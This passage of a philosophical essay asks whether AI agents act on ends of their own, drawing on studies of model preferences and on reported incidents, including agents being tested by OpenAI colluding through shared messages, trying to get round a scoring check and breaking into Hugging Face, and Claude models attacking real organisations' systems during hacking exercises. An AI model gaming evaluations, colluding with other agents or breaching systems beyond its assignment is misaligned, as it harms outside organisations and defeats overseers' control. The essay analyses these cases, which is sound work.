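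Bruiger partly recognises this. He describes self-replicating machines that compete with nature for resources without being organisms or having any experience, and fears "a machine death of the universe". Those machines would still be tools, or at most close to the threshold of becoming tool-users, so keeping machines from crossing that threshold wouldn't be enough to keep them under control.

The third step also depends on where the machine's values came from. It seems true that nobody can guarantee how a machine will behave once it can revise its ends. But Diana's plan suggests that a maker who knew enough could choose a creature's values and they would still be the creature's own. Real engineers know far less than Diana, so Bruiger's warning may be good advice even though what he describes isn't strictly a contradiction. Unlike a dishwasher, a powerful machine with ends of its own might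 well have reasons to resist correction.

Bruiger's choice of words can make the threshold look simpler than it is. The robot that found a cleaning stick and fetched a bucket with it used a tool in the ordinary sense, at least if selecting and applying a thing is enough to count as tool use. It did so without anyone losing control of anything. Bruiger wants to prevent capable machines with their own ends, which are a much narrower category than machines that use tools.

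### A robot that doesn't do the dishes

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) thinks autonomy may be just what people should want in a very intelligent machine. He and Tae Wan Kim published a version under the same title in *AI Magazine* in 2019. In Hooker's sense, an autonomous being can act, and an action is behaviour that can be explained both by causes, such as brain chemistry or circuits, and by the being's reasons. Bruiger and the engineers both use the word "autonomy" differently from Hooker.

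A hiccup can be explained only by its causes, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by reasons. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when he asks why, says that its joints are rusty and a mechanic advised it to stay away from water. If he can routinely talk to it like this, and it is rational to explain what it does by the reasons it gives, he can regard it as an agent even if he also understands its program.

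The link to ethics comes from Kant. Reasons that justify my action must justify the same action for anyone else who has them. Suppose I lie because it is convenient. If everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve my purpose. Hooker concludes that my reasons contradict themselves and so can't explain what I did as an action. Unethical behaviour is therefore not an exercise of autonomy, and a truly autonomous machine would be an ethical one.

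This makes the conclusion true largely by definition. A burglar who studies a family's holidays, waits for them to leave and takes the silver has reasons that explain his behaviour. If he isn't really acting under Hooker's theory, then the theory uses "action" in a special sense, and the theft still harms the family. Similarly, a machine could work unsupervised, pursue its own ends and harm people. Hooker would deny that it was truly autonomous, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. He acknowledges that attempts to build autonomous machines will sometimes produce "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards against them.

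Hooker and Bruiger therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker thinks engineers could implant ethical goals in an autonomous machine without compromising its autonomy. "After all, nature and society do the same to us," he writes. In Bruiger's terms, a machine with implanted goals would probably still be a tool. If someone did build a machine with its own values and perfect ethics, both might be right about it, since a thoroughly honest employee is also hard to control when her employer wants her to lie.

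Hooker also concludes that people would owe such machines respect for their autonomy. He holds, roughly, that it is wrong to choose a plan if one must rationally believe it conflicts with another agent's ethical plan. So he couldn't throw his household robot away because he wanted a new one, or lock it in a closet against its will while he went on holiday. If it smashed furniture between chores, he could install a fix that stopped only the smashing. He recognises that people might accumulate obsolete robots they couldn't ethically get rid of, and considers whether to build them to be mortal. Bryson's advice to make only robots that nobody owes anything to would avoid the problem, and Hooker doesn't go so far as to recommend building autonomous robots.

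He bases the duty on agency alone and leaves aside whether robots have welfare. But it is hard to see what the duty would protect in a machine with no ends of its own. Hooker says decisions are conditional: someone decides to cross the road *if* she wants a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. Suppose the robot's plan is to wash up tomorrow if its owner wants it to. When the owner replaces it with a new model, he no longer wants it to wash up, so the condition fails and he hasn't interfered with the plan. He would interfere only if the robot had a plan that didn't depend on his wishes, such as finishing a picture it had been painting in the evenings.

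## Do present AI agents act on ends of their own?

If a household robot kept working on a picture after its owner had lost all interest in the picture, that would be fairly good evidence that the robot had an end of its own. The evidence about present AI systems is less direct. Researchers have asked language models which of two things they prefer, and have investigated AI agents that did things nobody had assigned them.

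### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of how the world might be, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each model had to say which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" would count as evenly split.

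From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because models don't always answer consistently, each utility varies around an average $m$ with a variance $v$. To predict how often the model picks outcome $a$ over outcome $b$, one divides the gap between their averages by a measure of how much the two utilities vary:

$$z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b}}$$

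The normal curve then turns $z$ into a probability, which is one half when $z$ is 0 and approaches 1 as $z$ grows. Suppose the parrot averages 1.2 and a free bicycle 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The gap is 0.8 and the denominator is 1, so the model should pick the parrot about 79 per cent of the time. The researchers look for the averages and variances that best fit the model's answers. If no values fit well, the model has no single consistent ranking.

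Larger models fitted better and had fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a watch, and the watch to the parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

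These results make it hard to dismiss the answers as noise, but having a consistent ranking is not the same as having an end. An actor who knew *Hamlet* well could answer 500 such questions as Hamlet, with hardly any cycles in the preferences, and still not want to avenge anyone. The choices were also hypothetical, so nothing depended on the answers.

The models' rankings also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

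### A neutral answer

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared willing to give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the differences between countries came partly from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

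The forced choices are still informative, because a model with no leaning should have split its answers evenly, and GPT-4o didn't. A woman who says she doesn't mind which of two cups she gets may still take the blue one nine times out of ten, but that doesn't show that she would pay extra for it or that getting blue cups is one of her goals in life. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so they did not exactly repeat the original experiment.

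They found similar problems elsewhere. They gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys, changing only the order of the possible answers or whether the models replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than a typical difference between countries. In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results substantially, most of all for letters that stressed the long term or the short term. If a preference governed a system's other goals, one would expect it to stay the same when the system was asked for reasons.

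Khan and colleagues do not dismiss such tests, and they allow that preferences may be stable in particular cases. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones might be more consistent. Even if they are, we would learn only which answers they tend to give.

### Choosing tasks

A choice between tasks is somewhat better evidence, because the model may have to do the task it chose. Anthropic described tests of this kind in the system card, a report it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model avoided tasks that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones.

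Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, which it had also trained to refuse harmful requests. The model's aversion to harm might therefore be only a result of that training. It could also be both trained and the model's own, as with the daughter whose parents chose genes that would make her love the piano. To find out whether the preference governs anything, researchers would have to set it against something else the model prefers. For example, they could offer the model a dull task that would prevent some harm and an interesting one that wouldn't, and then vary how much harm was at stake.

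A model's statements about a kind of conduct may also be a poor guide to its behavior. Anthropic reports in a later assessment that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business, and found justifications for it, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. People do this too, and when a man calls price-fixing wrong and then fixes prices, we learn more about his ends from his conduct than from his words.

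### What a chatbot might want

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it can be applied without looking for a feeling of wanting.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a cake recipe and mentions that his daughter can't eat eggs. It gives him a recipe with mashed banana instead. When he says he has no bananas, it suggests yoghurt, and when he adds that she can't have milk either, it withdraws the yoghurt. We can explain all three replies by saying that the chatbot wants him to end up with a cake she can eat. It is also true that the chatbot produces likely words, but we can't tell from that which words to expect. An interpretationist therefore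 has some reason to say that the chatbot wants to help him.

A few helpful replies may not be enough to show that an AI agent has ends of its own. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have robust dispositions to act, as well as whether they represent the world internally. They consider it debatable whether models have the kind of beliefs and desires involved in making complex plans. GPT-4o's answers about countries would be poor evidence of a robust disposition. The hypothesis that it values Japanese lives more predicts only its forced answers, while the hypothesis that it values all lives equally predicts only its neutral ones. An interpretationist should probably say that GPT-4o had no settled desire about whose lives to favor.

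Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are much more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "I would prefer the parrot" hasn't told anyone what it prefers.

Their argument is a serious problem for research that relies on asking models questions. It is less so for the interpretationist, who can treat the printed words as behaviour to explain, whatever they mean. The argument also concerns the intentions needed for language. The crow that lifted a ball on a stick presumably wasn't trying to say anything, but it seems to have had an end. So a model's conduct might be evidence of an end even if its words mean nothing.

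### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

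Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness, and its instructions made clear that no other method would count. Many of the agents couldn't do this, because the weakness they were given didn't allow a break-in. Within hours, the agents had found the answers another way, but they believed that the scoring system would check their method. They spent the next few days trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

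An early news report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the goal of the attack was to steal test solutions. METR judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation was scored. It examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
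|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring system seemed to be the main reason in about 60 per cent of cases. But other AI agents classified the cases, and METR's staff did not have time to check their work carefully.

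METR's table also calls for caution, because the reasoning that the agents wrote down may not be reliable. Anthropic revised its account of three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It first suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed, as they had written, that they were in a simulation. It later found that their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model said it believed.

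### Three readings of the same conduct

On one reading, the agents at Hugging Face pursued an assigned end too far, like a courier who drives through somebody's hedge to deliver a parcel by noon. On another, training had given them an end that nobody assigned in this exercise, such as passing by any means. On the most dramatic reading, they had an end of their own.

The courier reading fits Anthropic's incidents fairly well. Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task". Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers reran the model from points partway through and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. This suggests it was acting on what it took the assignment to be.

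Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of the exercise, it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. All three had the same assignment, so the difference must lie in the models, probably in their training. But a tendency to be reckless isn't an end, because two agents can have the same end and differ in how much harm they are willing to do to achieve it.

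The courier reading is less convincing for Hugging Face. The agents knew that their actions weren't part of the exercise. One wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Their interest in the scoring system also suggests that they wanted to pass rather than use the skill the exercise was meant to test, much as a student who copies an essay still wants the mark. Training that rewards high scores could plausibly produce that aim. But the agents might also have thought that passing was the assignment, since their instructions mentioned failing.

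Several experiments would help to decide between the readings.

| What researchers could do | Assigned end pursued too far | End instilled by training | End of the agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it unmistakable that the assignment excludes the break-in | The agent stops | It may continue if a break-in could still get it a pass | It continues if the break-in still serves its end |
| Cancel the exercise and the score | The agent stops | It stops, but seeks a pass again in later exercises | It carries on if it can, or takes the end up again elsewhere |
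| Train a similar model without the suspected rewards | The conduct changes little | The conduct becomes rarer | It may also become rarer, since an own end can come from training |

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models in similar situations after serious incidents, search the training data, and remove parts of it to see what changes. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Anthropic examined the training of its own models and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

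Removing training data could show where an end came from, but not whether it was the agent's own. Ernie's wish for a footbridge came from Diana, but it was still his. Cancelling the exercise would be a better test of ownership. If the agents kept studying scoring systems when there was nothing left to score, and gave up other things to do so, it would be much harder to attribute the end to OpenAI.

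The best candidate in METR's report for an end beyond passing is helping other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One still had a very large budget left but gave in after others urged it on, and wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This may have been less altruistic than it looks. Many of the volunteers, including that one, believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. Another agent called off an experiment minutes before handing in its work because the risk to its own result seemed too high. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. A fair test would give an agent a task it could still complete and see whether it gave up completing it to help a stranger whose success would never count toward its own.

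### Money for a phone number

An agent may seek money, computing power or more time only as a means to something else. During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider. If money had been its end, a free email address would not have been a substitute.

Money here was an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. An agent booking a venue and an agent sorting photographs will both do better with more computing power, and neither will finish if somebody switches it off. So if one of them tries to avoid shutdown, we can infer that it can connect means with ends, but not whose end it is serving.

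Mazeika and colleagues found signs that models value some things for what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two final outcomes. For example, the first starting point might lead to the good outcome 70 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent. If a model values the starting points as means, its utilities for them should reflect those chances. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities did so. When the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, the pattern disappeared.

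They also found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Almost any goal gives a reason to avoid losing it, as with the chess program that wouldn't give up chess, so this aversion may not show that the models are attached to values of their own. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

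Researchers can test whether an agent treats something as a means or an end by giving it a task where that thing is useless as a means. Suppose an agent is copying files to a new computer, and the last step requires somebody to switch the agent off. If it had avoided shutdown only to finish its tasks, it should now accept being switched off. If it still tried to stay on, and did so across very different tasks, staying on would begin to look like an end in itself.

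The agents at Hugging Face mostly didn't act as if survival were their main concern. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to one with a larger budget when its own was running low, and others accepted experiments that could end their runs. An agent that behaves this way might still have some end of its own, though probably not survival.

### How the main views would read these findings

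Someone who thinks machines only carry out other people's purposes will say that people wrote the exercises, the rewards and most of the text the models learned from. On this view, the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are people's preferences rearranged, and the break-in was a badly designed test. Bryson would also warn that talk of what the agents wanted can distract from what OpenAI did. But nobody at OpenAI wanted information about a check that OpenAI wasn't running, so this view faces the same difficulty here as it did with the litter robot.

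Jaeger and others who tie purposes to life would look for something at stake for the agent, and would find very little. When an agent's run ended, OpenAI could start another from the same model, whereas no one can restart a hare that has died. One agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it has no gut, and people often write the same thing. Better scores on consistency tests would not change these thinkers' view. They would be more interested in a machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts, even if it couldn't answer questions.

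If a user is anything that selects and applies things toward a goal, the agents' conduct is what matters. They dropped routes that failed, tried others, and chose them for what they could do. On this definition they were plainly using software, whether the goal was OpenAI's, a product of training, or their own. The shifting survey answers are a reason to doubt that GPT-4o had a goal concerning foreigners' lives, but not a reason to doubt that an agent searching for a way to pass has a goal.

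The view that a thing can use and be used at once fits the message board especially well. OpenAI was using the agents to measure how well its models could hack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients recruited others, so it was using agents that were themselves using agents. Köhler would still hold people responsible, just as he would ask who built the kennel and whether anyone had checked the door if a police dog got loose and led the other dogs into a neighbour's house.
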